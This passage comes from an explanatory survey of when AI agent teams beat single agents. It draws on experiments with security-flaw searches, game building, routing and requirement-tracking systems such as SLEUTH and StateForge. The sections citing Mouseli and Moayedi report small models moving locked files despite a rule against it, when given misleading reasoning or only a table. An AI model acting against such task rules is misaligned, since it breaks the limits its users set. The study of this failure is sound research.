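Searching for security flaws suits a team because an agent can examine one part of a program without waiting for another to finish. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, but they shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided which reported flaws were real and new. Using Claude Mythos Preview, this group found 266 flaws, while agents that worked independently on assigned sections of the code found 21.

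The difference is much smaller after accounting for how the tests were run. The coordinated group used 27 million tokens and found about 9.9 flaws per million, while the independent agents used 6.5 million and found about 3.2 per million. About half of the flaws the coordinated group found were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to look. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw if only flaws in those directories are counted.

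Both groups used many agents, so the test measures the benefit of coordinating agents, not the benefit of using many instead of one. It still shows that coordination can change what agents find, since only 12 flaws appeared on both groups' lists. Agents in the coordinated group built their own tools, specialised in particular types of flaw and moved to wherever they expected to find more. The choice of model also mattered, as a coordinated group using Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

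Anthropic also tested groups on work whose parts depend on one another. Between 10 and 80 agents spent 12 hours trying to build a text-based fantasy game. Giving them specific roles or putting one agent in charge made little difference, and all the games were poor. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by rarely working on the same files. Only Sonnet 5 agents often worked on the same files and still completed most of their changes. Anthropic attributes the games' low quality partly to the models' poor taste in games, so better coordination alone might not have produced a good one.

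Research questions can be even easier to divide than software, because agents can read about different topics at the same time. In Anthropic's 2025 research system, Claude Opus 4 led a group of Claude Sonnet 4 agents. The system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% in an internal evaluation, according to a passage quoted by Willison. Anthropic found the biggest benefits on questions with several independent lines of inquiry. However, the comparison didn't use equal resources, and Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic as reporting a 15-fold increase in token use.

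Teams can also help with difficult problems that nobody knows how to divide. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), the agents have no roles. Each works on the whole problem and posts its findings in a shared directory. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that agents must learn by playing, a team solved as many tasks as four times as many agents working independently, and the advantage grew with team size.

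Park and colleagues also asked agents to write the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits with high accuracy. A team of four using GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one in 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent agents and 2,461 for the best human solution. When one agent on a team finds a useful trick, the others can build on it.

However, independent agents could do better than agents that shared ideas when computation was limited or when there was no clear measure of progress. A program's size is easy to check, so agents can tell at once whether a shared idea helps, but the clinic problem has no such check.

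For ordinary software projects, the cost of a team may be hard to justify. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents and teams on Vibe Code Bench, using GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much. Of the four combinations of model and reasoning effort, only Sol at medium effort showed a statistically significant difference in score between single agents and teams. Vals AI suggests that developers considering a team also try giving one agent more reasoning effort.

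### Deciding before the work starts

The choice between one agent and a team should start with the task. Anthropic's guide to its coding assistant recommends subagents for parallel work, for searching a large body of code and for a fresh review. A summary of Anthropic's advice on daily.dev recommends against them for steps that depend on one another, changes to the same file, small tasks, and work that requires agents to talk to each other. This advice fits the experiments well. Finance-Agent and the bug search mostly meet the conditions for using subagents, while PlanCraft and the fantasy game don't.

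The right structure still depends on the details. Lattimer and colleagues report that choosing a better structure for the same ten agents raised the score on the ProgramLab benchmark by up to 13 points. A developer who gets disappointing results from one team might therefore do better with another structure. But trying many structures takes time and money, and a fair comparison would require the same effort to improve the single agent.

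Mixing models does not easily solve the problem. In a preliminary test on BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues found that orchestrator teams with both strong and weak models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the strong model. Mixed debating teams scored 2 points higher, a gain they attribute largely to the stronger model.

### Folding subagents into one agent

Some companies build their agents to match their organisation chart, with an orchestrator above separate subagents for invoices, shipping and returns. Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) advises developers on when to move such subagents back into the main agent's loop. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German news report, describes the reasons and the alternative.

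Anthropic recommends a single agent that loads specialised knowledge only when it needs it. This knowledge is stored as "skills", which are instructions for particular kinds of work. The agent can also search for tools, so its context doesn't need to include every tool's description from the start. If a customer asks to return a damaged parcel and get a refund, the agent can load the instructions for returns and then those for invoices, while the customer's request stays in its context.

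This design still gives each job its own tailored instructions, which is one of the main benefits of a team, but removes the handoffs. It resembles the experiment in which Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues had one agent play every role, with mostly similar results. It doesn't run jobs in parallel or give each one a separate context, so it is a poor replacement for subagents that search many documents at once.

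KIberblick lists several problems that Anthropic saw in large organisations. Details get lost in handoffs. Different departments build overlapping subagents without common standards. Each department adds its own rules to a shared prompt until the rules conflict. Each tests its own subagent, but nobody measures whether the customer gets the right result. These problems come partly from how people divide responsibility, so a single agent could still end up with contradictory skills.

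The evidence for folding a team into a single agent is mostly practical experience. According to KIberblick, Anthropic found that one agent with skills often did better than either a team or one enormous prompt, and was usually cheaper and faster. A single customer, which Anthropic doesn't name, measured about twice the speed of its earlier team.

### Routing each request

A developer can use a single agent for some requests and a team for others. Gao and colleagues propose two ways to do this. With routing, the software decides in advance which one should handle a request. With a cascade, the single agent tries first, and the software passes the request to the team only if the answer seems inadequate.

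Suppose a single agent costs 1 cent per request and a team costs 10 cents. A cascade that sends a fifth of requests to the team costs 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 cents on average, compared with 10 cents for sending every request to the team. Its accuracy, however, depends on detecting which of the single agent's answers are wrong. If the agent confidently returns the wrong answer of 190 for the clinic problem, the software may never send the problem to the team. The software may also send the team a problem that the single agent answered correctly, and the team may replace that answer with a wrong one.

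Gao and colleagues found that the two systems were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of examples across the datasets tested. Choosing correctly between them can therefore affect accuracy on only about a fifth of requests. If each system were right on half of those, perfect routing would score ten percentage points higher than either system alone. On the other 80%, routing can still save money by choosing the cheaper system.

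They report that combining the two improved accuracy by 1.1% to 12%. The cost savings are less clear, since the abstract gives a maximum of 20% and the introduction gives 88.1%.

Routing may also help less as models improve. On HumanEval's programming tasks, MetaGPT originally raised accuracy from 67.0% to 87.7% with ChatGPT. When Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the single agent scored 90.2% and the team 93.2%. On MBPP, another set of programming tasks, a different team's advantage shrank from 16.0 points to 1.2. A developer who set up a router for an older model would need to retest it after an upgrade, because a single agent may now be able to handle requests that once needed a team.

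## Extracting the requirements first, and keeping them in view

Teams lose track of a question's conditions at handoffs and drift from the question, so an obvious remedy is to write down what a correct answer requires before any agent starts solving the problem. Several agents that keep such a list have done better than similar agents without one, though some of the best results come from single agents. The list helps little if it leaves out a condition or if the model doesn't reason before acting on it.

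### From a question to a list

In its simplest form, the remedy has four steps:

1. An agent reads the question without trying to solve it.
2. It lists the quantity the question asks for, the conditions on that quantity, and the form of the answer.
3. The software gives the list to every agent that works on the question.
4. Before the team returns an answer, an agent checks it against each item on the list.

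For the clinic problem, the list would be:

- Quantity: a number of patients seen
- Conditions: only patients who had cancelled, and only those seen that week
- Form: a whole number

Suppose the planner makes the same mistake as before. The second worker now also has the list, so it can limit its count to patients who cancelled and report 10. If it still reports 190, the aggregator can reject that answer without solving the problem, because only 30 patients cancelled. The aggregator's instructions forbid it to work out the right answer, so the software must then send the step back to the worker.

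This check is better at catching answers to the wrong question than mistakes in working out the answer. If an agent wrongly subtracts 10 from 30 and answers 20, the answer still meets every requirement on the list, because it is a whole number of patients and doesn't exceed 30.

The list of requirements adds only about 40 tokens to each call in this example, and a developer can put it in typed fields. Agents have the list from the start, whereas they get DRIFTPolicy's advice only after a debate has gone wrong.

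### When the list leaves something out

Suppose the extractor makes the planner's mistake and lists only "number of patients seen that week" and "a whole number". The second worker returns 190, and the aggregator approves it because 190 is a whole number of patients seen that week. The aggregator can't catch the mistake because it checks the answer against the same faulty list that every other agent received.

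The remedy therefore works only if the extractor is more reliable than the rest of the team. Suppose a team without a list loses a condition on 10% of questions. With a list, the extractor omits a condition 5% of the time, which always leads to a wrong answer, and the solvers ignore a listed condition 2% of the time. The team then goes wrong on

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 ≈ 6.9%

of questions. If the extractor omitted a condition 10% of the time, the error rate would be 11.8%, and the team would be better off without the list.

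Solvers that also have the original question could notice the omission, but they may follow the text they receive instead. In *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026), two small models had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. Neither model moved a locked file when it used its own reasoning. The researchers then replaced each model's reasoning with reasoning it had written for a version of the task in which the file was unlocked. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104, although the correct lock status was still in their context.

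When the researchers changed only the statements about the lock in the reasoning, the decision changed in just one case. A wrong plan may therefore mislead a model more than a wrong entry in a list, which is a reason not to have the extractor plan the solution too.

### Giving the job to a separate agent

*Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026) presents software that designs a team of agents from a description of a type of task. For the reading-comprehension benchmark DROP, it built a team of four. A passage analyst collects names, numbers and dates, a question classifier works out what the question asks for, a reasoning agent calculates the answer, and a formatter puts it in the required form.

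The classifier assigns each question to one of ten types, such as counting, subtraction or unanswerable. It also writes a plan and lists the facts needed for the calculation. In one example, the question is how many field goals there were in an American football game, so the classifier labels it as counting and lists the two field goals in the passage. Extracting these requirements solves most of the problem, because the reasoning agent then only has to count the field goals listed.

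In the team for competition mathematics, the classifier restates the problem as a brief containing the given facts, the constraints and the quantity to find. In one problem, the answer is a sum that must be written as a common fraction. The brief includes that requirement, and the team correctly answers 14/3. But the solver's specified inputs are only the brief and some labels, not the original problem, and the agent that verifies the solution also works from the brief. If the brief left out a condition, neither agent could recover it.

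With GPT-4o mini, Meta-Agent scored 82.7 on DROP, compared with 80.6 for AFlow's automatically designed workflow and 78.8 for self-consistency. On difficult MATH problems, it scored 69.6%, compared with 56.2% for AFlow and 50.4% for self-consistency. It did worse than AFlow on HotpotQA. These are single runs, and Xu and Tai don't report how much computation each system used.

Xu and Tai also removed stages of the design process one at a time. Removing the stage that extracts a goal and constraints from the task description lowered the score on DROP by 2.4 points, and removing verification lowered it by 7.1. But the extraction stage works on the description of the whole benchmark, not on each question. They never removed the question classifier from a finished team or gave its output to a single model, so their results don't show how much the classifier contributes.

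Tran and Kiela's parallel-roles team also has an agent for this job, the fact extractor. The team did worse than the single agent at every token limit except the lowest. But this is a weak test of extracting requirements first, because the extractor works at the same time as the two solvers, so they never receive its list. Only the aggregator does, and its prompt has no instruction to check the candidate answers against the list. The extractor also uses up to a quarter of the team's thinking budget.

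The team beat the ensemble, in which every worker simply answers the question, by 4.8 points at 1,000 tokens but by only 0.3 points at 10,000 tokens. Even the larger lead may not be due to the extractor, since the team also had a skeptic and the ensemble sampled its answers with more randomness.

### Asking the solver to examine the question

A solver can instead list the requirements in its own context. Prompt developers have long tried similar ideas, such as having a model read the question twice or write a plan before solving. Self-Ask, an early method, has the model break a question into smaller ones and answer them in order.

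These methods don't necessarily help a recent model. *Track, Rank, Crack* (Liu, 2026) tested Self-Ask with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the four-hop questions of MuSiQue. Accuracy was 38.5% with Self-Ask and 42.0% with ReAct, a standard method in which an agent alternates between reasoning and using tools.

Tran and Kiela had mixed results with their longer prompt, in which they asked the model to identify ambiguities and interpretations before answering. The table shows the percentage accuracy with this prompt and with the ordinary one.

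| Model and questions | Ordinary, 1,000 tokens | Longer, 1,000 tokens | Ordinary, 10,000 tokens | Longer, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, FRAMES | 25.2 | 23.5 | 26.3 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, MuSiQue | 26.0 | 23.1 | 27.1 | 24.8 |
| DeepSeek, FRAMES | 44.8 | 44.8 | 45.6 | 44.5 |
| DeepSeek, MuSiQue | 40.7 | 40.2 | 41.7 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, FRAMES | 55.1 | 48.4 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
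| Gemini 2.5 Flash, MuSiQue | 33.1 | 35.4 | 33.8 | 36.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, FRAMES | 68.0 | 61.0 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MuSiQue | 41.3 | 41.4 | 42.8 | 43.6 |

At the 1,000- and 10,000-token limits, the longer prompt helped only the Gemini models, and only on MuSiQue. On FRAMES, it lowered both Gemini models' scores by about seven points at the lower limit and made almost no difference at the higher one.

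The gains may come from more thinking rather than a better reading of the question. On MuSiQue, with a limit of 10,000 thinking tokens, the longer prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's use from 1,687 to 3,000 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 1,522 to 2,199, by the API's count. Qwen used slightly fewer tokens with the longer prompt, and its accuracy fell.

Looking for ambiguities also differs from listing requirements. The clinic problem has one clear meaning, so a prompt that demands a second interpretation might lead a model to consider counting all the patients when it otherwise wouldn't.

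### Keeping a record during the work

An agent updates the requirement record as the work goes on, so the record, unlike a list written at the start, shows which requirements the agents have already met.

*Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a record on questions that an agent answers by searching a collection of documents. One question asks who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. The publisher was Frederick Douglass, and the expected answer is Helen Pitts Douglass. An ordinary search agent found William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper but didn't publish it, and spent its remaining searches on Nell's marriage.

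Their system, ExecutionRAG, works as follows:

1. The agent searches once using the whole question.
2. From the question and the results, the model lists the smaller questions that it has to answer.
3. The agent chooses an open item, searches for it, and records any passages that support an answer.
4. The model marks the item as resolved if it has enough evidence, or drops it if later evidence contradicts it.
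5. The agent answers when no items are open or when it runs out of searches.

Ordinary software keeps every passage the agent has recorded and prevents items from disappearing without a stated reason, but the model still decides when an item is resolved. In the newspaper example, the agent identified Douglass with its first search and found the answer with its second.

The comparison system, A-RAG, used the same model (GPT-4o mini), search tools and documents, but had no record. On 1,000 MuSiQue questions, the record raised accuracy from 44.9% to 50.2% with one search model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, but only from 42.3% to 42.8% with another, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, another multi-hop question set, the gains were 14.5 and 13.1 points, respectively.

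Wei and colleagues also counted the causes of wrong answers on MuSiQue:

| Cause | MiniLM, no record | MiniLM, record | Qwen3, no record | Qwen3, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never found a required passage | 382 | 234 | 383 | 274 |
| Reasoning error | 52 | 138 | 45 | 121 |
| Gave up | 36 | 70 | 69 | 99 |
| Two scoring methods disagreed | 81 | 91 | 80 | 78 |
| Total | 551 | 533 | 577 | 572 |

They conclude that the record helps the agent find evidence, and that the main remaining problem is judging whether the evidence is sufficient. But the first row probably overstates the improvement. When an agent with a record marks an item as resolved too early, the researchers count a reasoning error even if a required passage is missing, whereas they generally count the same mistake by an agent without a record as a missing passage. Adding the first two rows together avoids this problem and shrinks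 the reductions from 148 and 109 to 62 and 33.

The totals also don't quite fit the accuracy scores. With MiniLM, 533 wrong answers would mean an accuracy of 46.7%, not 50.2%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and explain that the totals come from a separate analysis.

Much of the gain on MuSiQue came from having a list at all. When the model wrote the list once and never updated it, accuracy was 48.3%, 3.4 points above A-RAG and 1.9 below the full system. When it wrote the list from the question alone, without the first search, accuracy was 48.7%. The full record nearly doubled the cost per question, from $0.0034 to $0.0064, so the extra model calls may explain part of the gain. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, both systems retrieved about the same amount of text, but the record raised the cost by 44%.

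### Recording facts as well as open questions

Liu's system, SLEUTH, is a single agent that keeps a more detailed record and needs only a prompt. After each search, it writes out three lists:

- facts it has confirmed, with their sources
- possible answers, ranked by the evidence for them
- open questions, each with a proposed search and a priority

The open question with the highest priority determines the next search. The table shows, for different kinds of record, how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave exactly the right answer to MuSiQue's 405 four-hop questions.

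| What the agent recorded | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ReAct) | 42.0 |
| Notes in any form | 41.7 |
| Facts | 49.9 |
| Facts and open questions | 47.7 |
| Facts and possible answers | 48.9 |
| All three (SLEUTH) | 53.1 |

Recording facts accounts for most of the improvement. Adding open questions, the part most like a list of unmet requirements, lowered the score by 2.2 points unless the agent also ranked possible answers. That drop is only about nine questions, so it may be due to chance. Liu suggests that open questions become useful when the agent has competing answers to choose between.

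The versions with structured records also had a rule to copy the answer's wording from the source, which helps when only an exact match counts. The rule is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because SLEUTH beat ReAct by just as much on a measure that gives credit for partial matches.

A detailed record made it harder for the agent to stop. Without a reminder to answer, SLEUTH ran out of turns on 24.7% of questions, and in 92% of those cases the correct answer was already in its history. Liu therefore added a reminder to answer after 14 of the 20 turns if the agent had confirmed at least two facts. The reminder raised SLEUTH's accuracy from 49.1% to 53.1%, but raised ReAct's by only 0.2 points. Wei and colleagues' agent had the opposite problem when it marked items as resolved too early, so a developer can't rely on the model alone to decide when a record is complete.

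The agent also has to keep the record consistently. With the original SLEUTH prompt, GLM-5 followed the format on only about 15% of its turns and scored 29.9% on the four-hop questions, below its 37.8% with ReAct. After Liu adapted the prompt and had software reject any response without the three lists, GLM-5 followed the format on about 99% of turns and scored 48.9%.

SLEUTH never retracts a confirmed fact. This keeps facts from getting lost, but it can also make an early mistake permanent. If an agent working on the clinic problem recorded "the question asks for all patients seen" as a fact, every later step would rely on that error.

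### When the request changes

A requirement that was correct at the start can become wrong. If the user in the clinic problem later asks for all the patients seen that week, an agent that keeps following the original requirements will return 10 instead of 190.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, turned 125 tasks, including programming, mathematics and database queries, into conversations in which the user adds, replaces or withdraws requirements. Their system, StateForge, has a tracker that updates a list of the current requirements after each message, deleting any that the user has replaced or withdrawn, along with conclusions that depended on them. The solver then receives the conversation and the list. A separate tracker records the required format, and a final check can make the solver try again if its answer doesn't follow that format.

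The table shows mean scores with Qwen3.5-122B, where 1 is the maximum.

| What the solver received | Mean score |
|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.367 |
| A running summary of the conversation (Deep Agents) | 0.354 |
| A compressed conversation (OpenHarness) | 0.392 |
| The conversation and StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| The conversation and a perfectly correct list | 0.549 |
| The final request in a single message | 0.778 |

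The 95% interval for StateForge's improvement over the conversation alone is 0.030 to 0.171. Summarising or compressing the conversation helped little or not at all. Zhang and colleagues point out that a summary can keep both an old requirement and its replacement, so the solver still has to work out which one applies.

The tracker's mistakes lowered the score, but correcting all of them wouldn't solve the problem. Even with a perfectly correct list, a solver scored 0.229 below one that received only the final request. The length of the conversation isn't the main reason, because a solver scored 0.734 when the conversation had the same number of turns but no changes to the requirements. The outdated requirements in the history seem to interfere even when the solver has the right list.

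An outdated record can also be worse than none. In one of Mouseli and Moayedi's tests, Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then received a message that the lock had changed. When it acted without reasoning, it moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its notes and in 10 without them. When it had the notes but reasoned before acting, it moved the file in 21 cases.

### When a correct record isn't enough

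Mouseli and Moayedi also tested whether an accurate record can replace reasoning. They took 400 saved points from the file task and had each model choose its next command after reading different text. The table shows what percentage of attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule about locked files.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% (21 of 43) | 40% (21 of 52) |
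| Accurate table of locks and locations | 32% (32 of 101) | 16% (20 of 128) |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% (3 of 52) | 4% (2 of 46) |

With the table, both models identified the locked files almost perfectly when asked, yet they often tried to move those files anyway. They also checked less and acted more. Qwen3-8B made more than twice as many attempts, so it broke the rule more often in total even though its rate of violations per attempt fell. The rate was about the same with no text as with filler text as long as the model's reasoning, so the benefit of reasoning comes from its content.

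The researchers tested the table only as a replacement for reasoning, and the two together might work better than either alone. The models are also small, and the table lists facts about the files, whereas a requirement list would contain the rule itself. But the result suggests a risk for teams in which some agents aren't supposed to reason about the question. An aggregator that has a perfect list of requirements but is only allowed to copy out a final answer could still return one that violates them.

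### Does the list help, or the extra agent?

A separate extractor gives a team both a list of requirements and an extra model call devoted to the question. SLEUTH shows that a single agent can benefit from keeping its own record, but Liu doesn't test whether a separate agent would keep it better.

Zhang and colleagues compared StateForge with two simpler systems that recap the conversation and use as many model calls and tokens. They found no clear difference in scores, so the extra calls or the recap itself may explain StateForge's improvement. With only 125 tasks, the test could have missed a moderate advantage for StateForge. A recap also repeats the current request to the solver, so it may help for the same reason as a list of requirements.

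They also trained a 35-billion-parameter model to keep track of changes in its own reasoning. Its score on changing requests rose from 0.296 to 0.461 without a separate tracker, but its score on single-message requests fell from 0.745 to 0.718. Training may therefore be an alternative to adding an agent.

A clearer test would use the same model, the same questions and the same total number of tokens in five arrangements:

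| Arrangement | Who lists the requirements | Who solves the question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain single agent | Nobody | One agent |
| Self-listing agent | The solver, in its own context | One agent |
| Extractor and solver | A separate agent | One agent with the question and list |
| Plain team | Nobody | A planner, workers and an aggregator |
| Team with extractor | A separate agent | The same team, all with the question and list |

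If the benefit comes from the list, the self-listing agent should beat the plain single agent and do about as well as the extractor and solver together. If a fresh agent reads questions more carefully, the extractor and solver should do better than the self-listing agent. If lists mainly fix problems with handoffs, adding the extractor should help the team more than it helps the single agent.

The token limit has to include the text of the list and the reasoning used to produce it, or the arrangements with a list will get more computation than those without. Another control could replace the list with a second copy of the question, to test whether listing the requirements does more than repeating them. People should also check the lists for omissions, to see whether a wrong answer came from a missing requirement or from a solver that ignored a listed one.

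The experiment would need many questions, because the arrangements will often be right or wrong on the same ones. When Tran and Kiela compared the single agent with the sequential team, using Gemini 2.5 Flash with 1,000 thinking tokens, exactly one of the two arrangements was right on 17% of the 1,175 MuSiQue questions. At that rate, the experiment would need about 1,450 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two arrangements.
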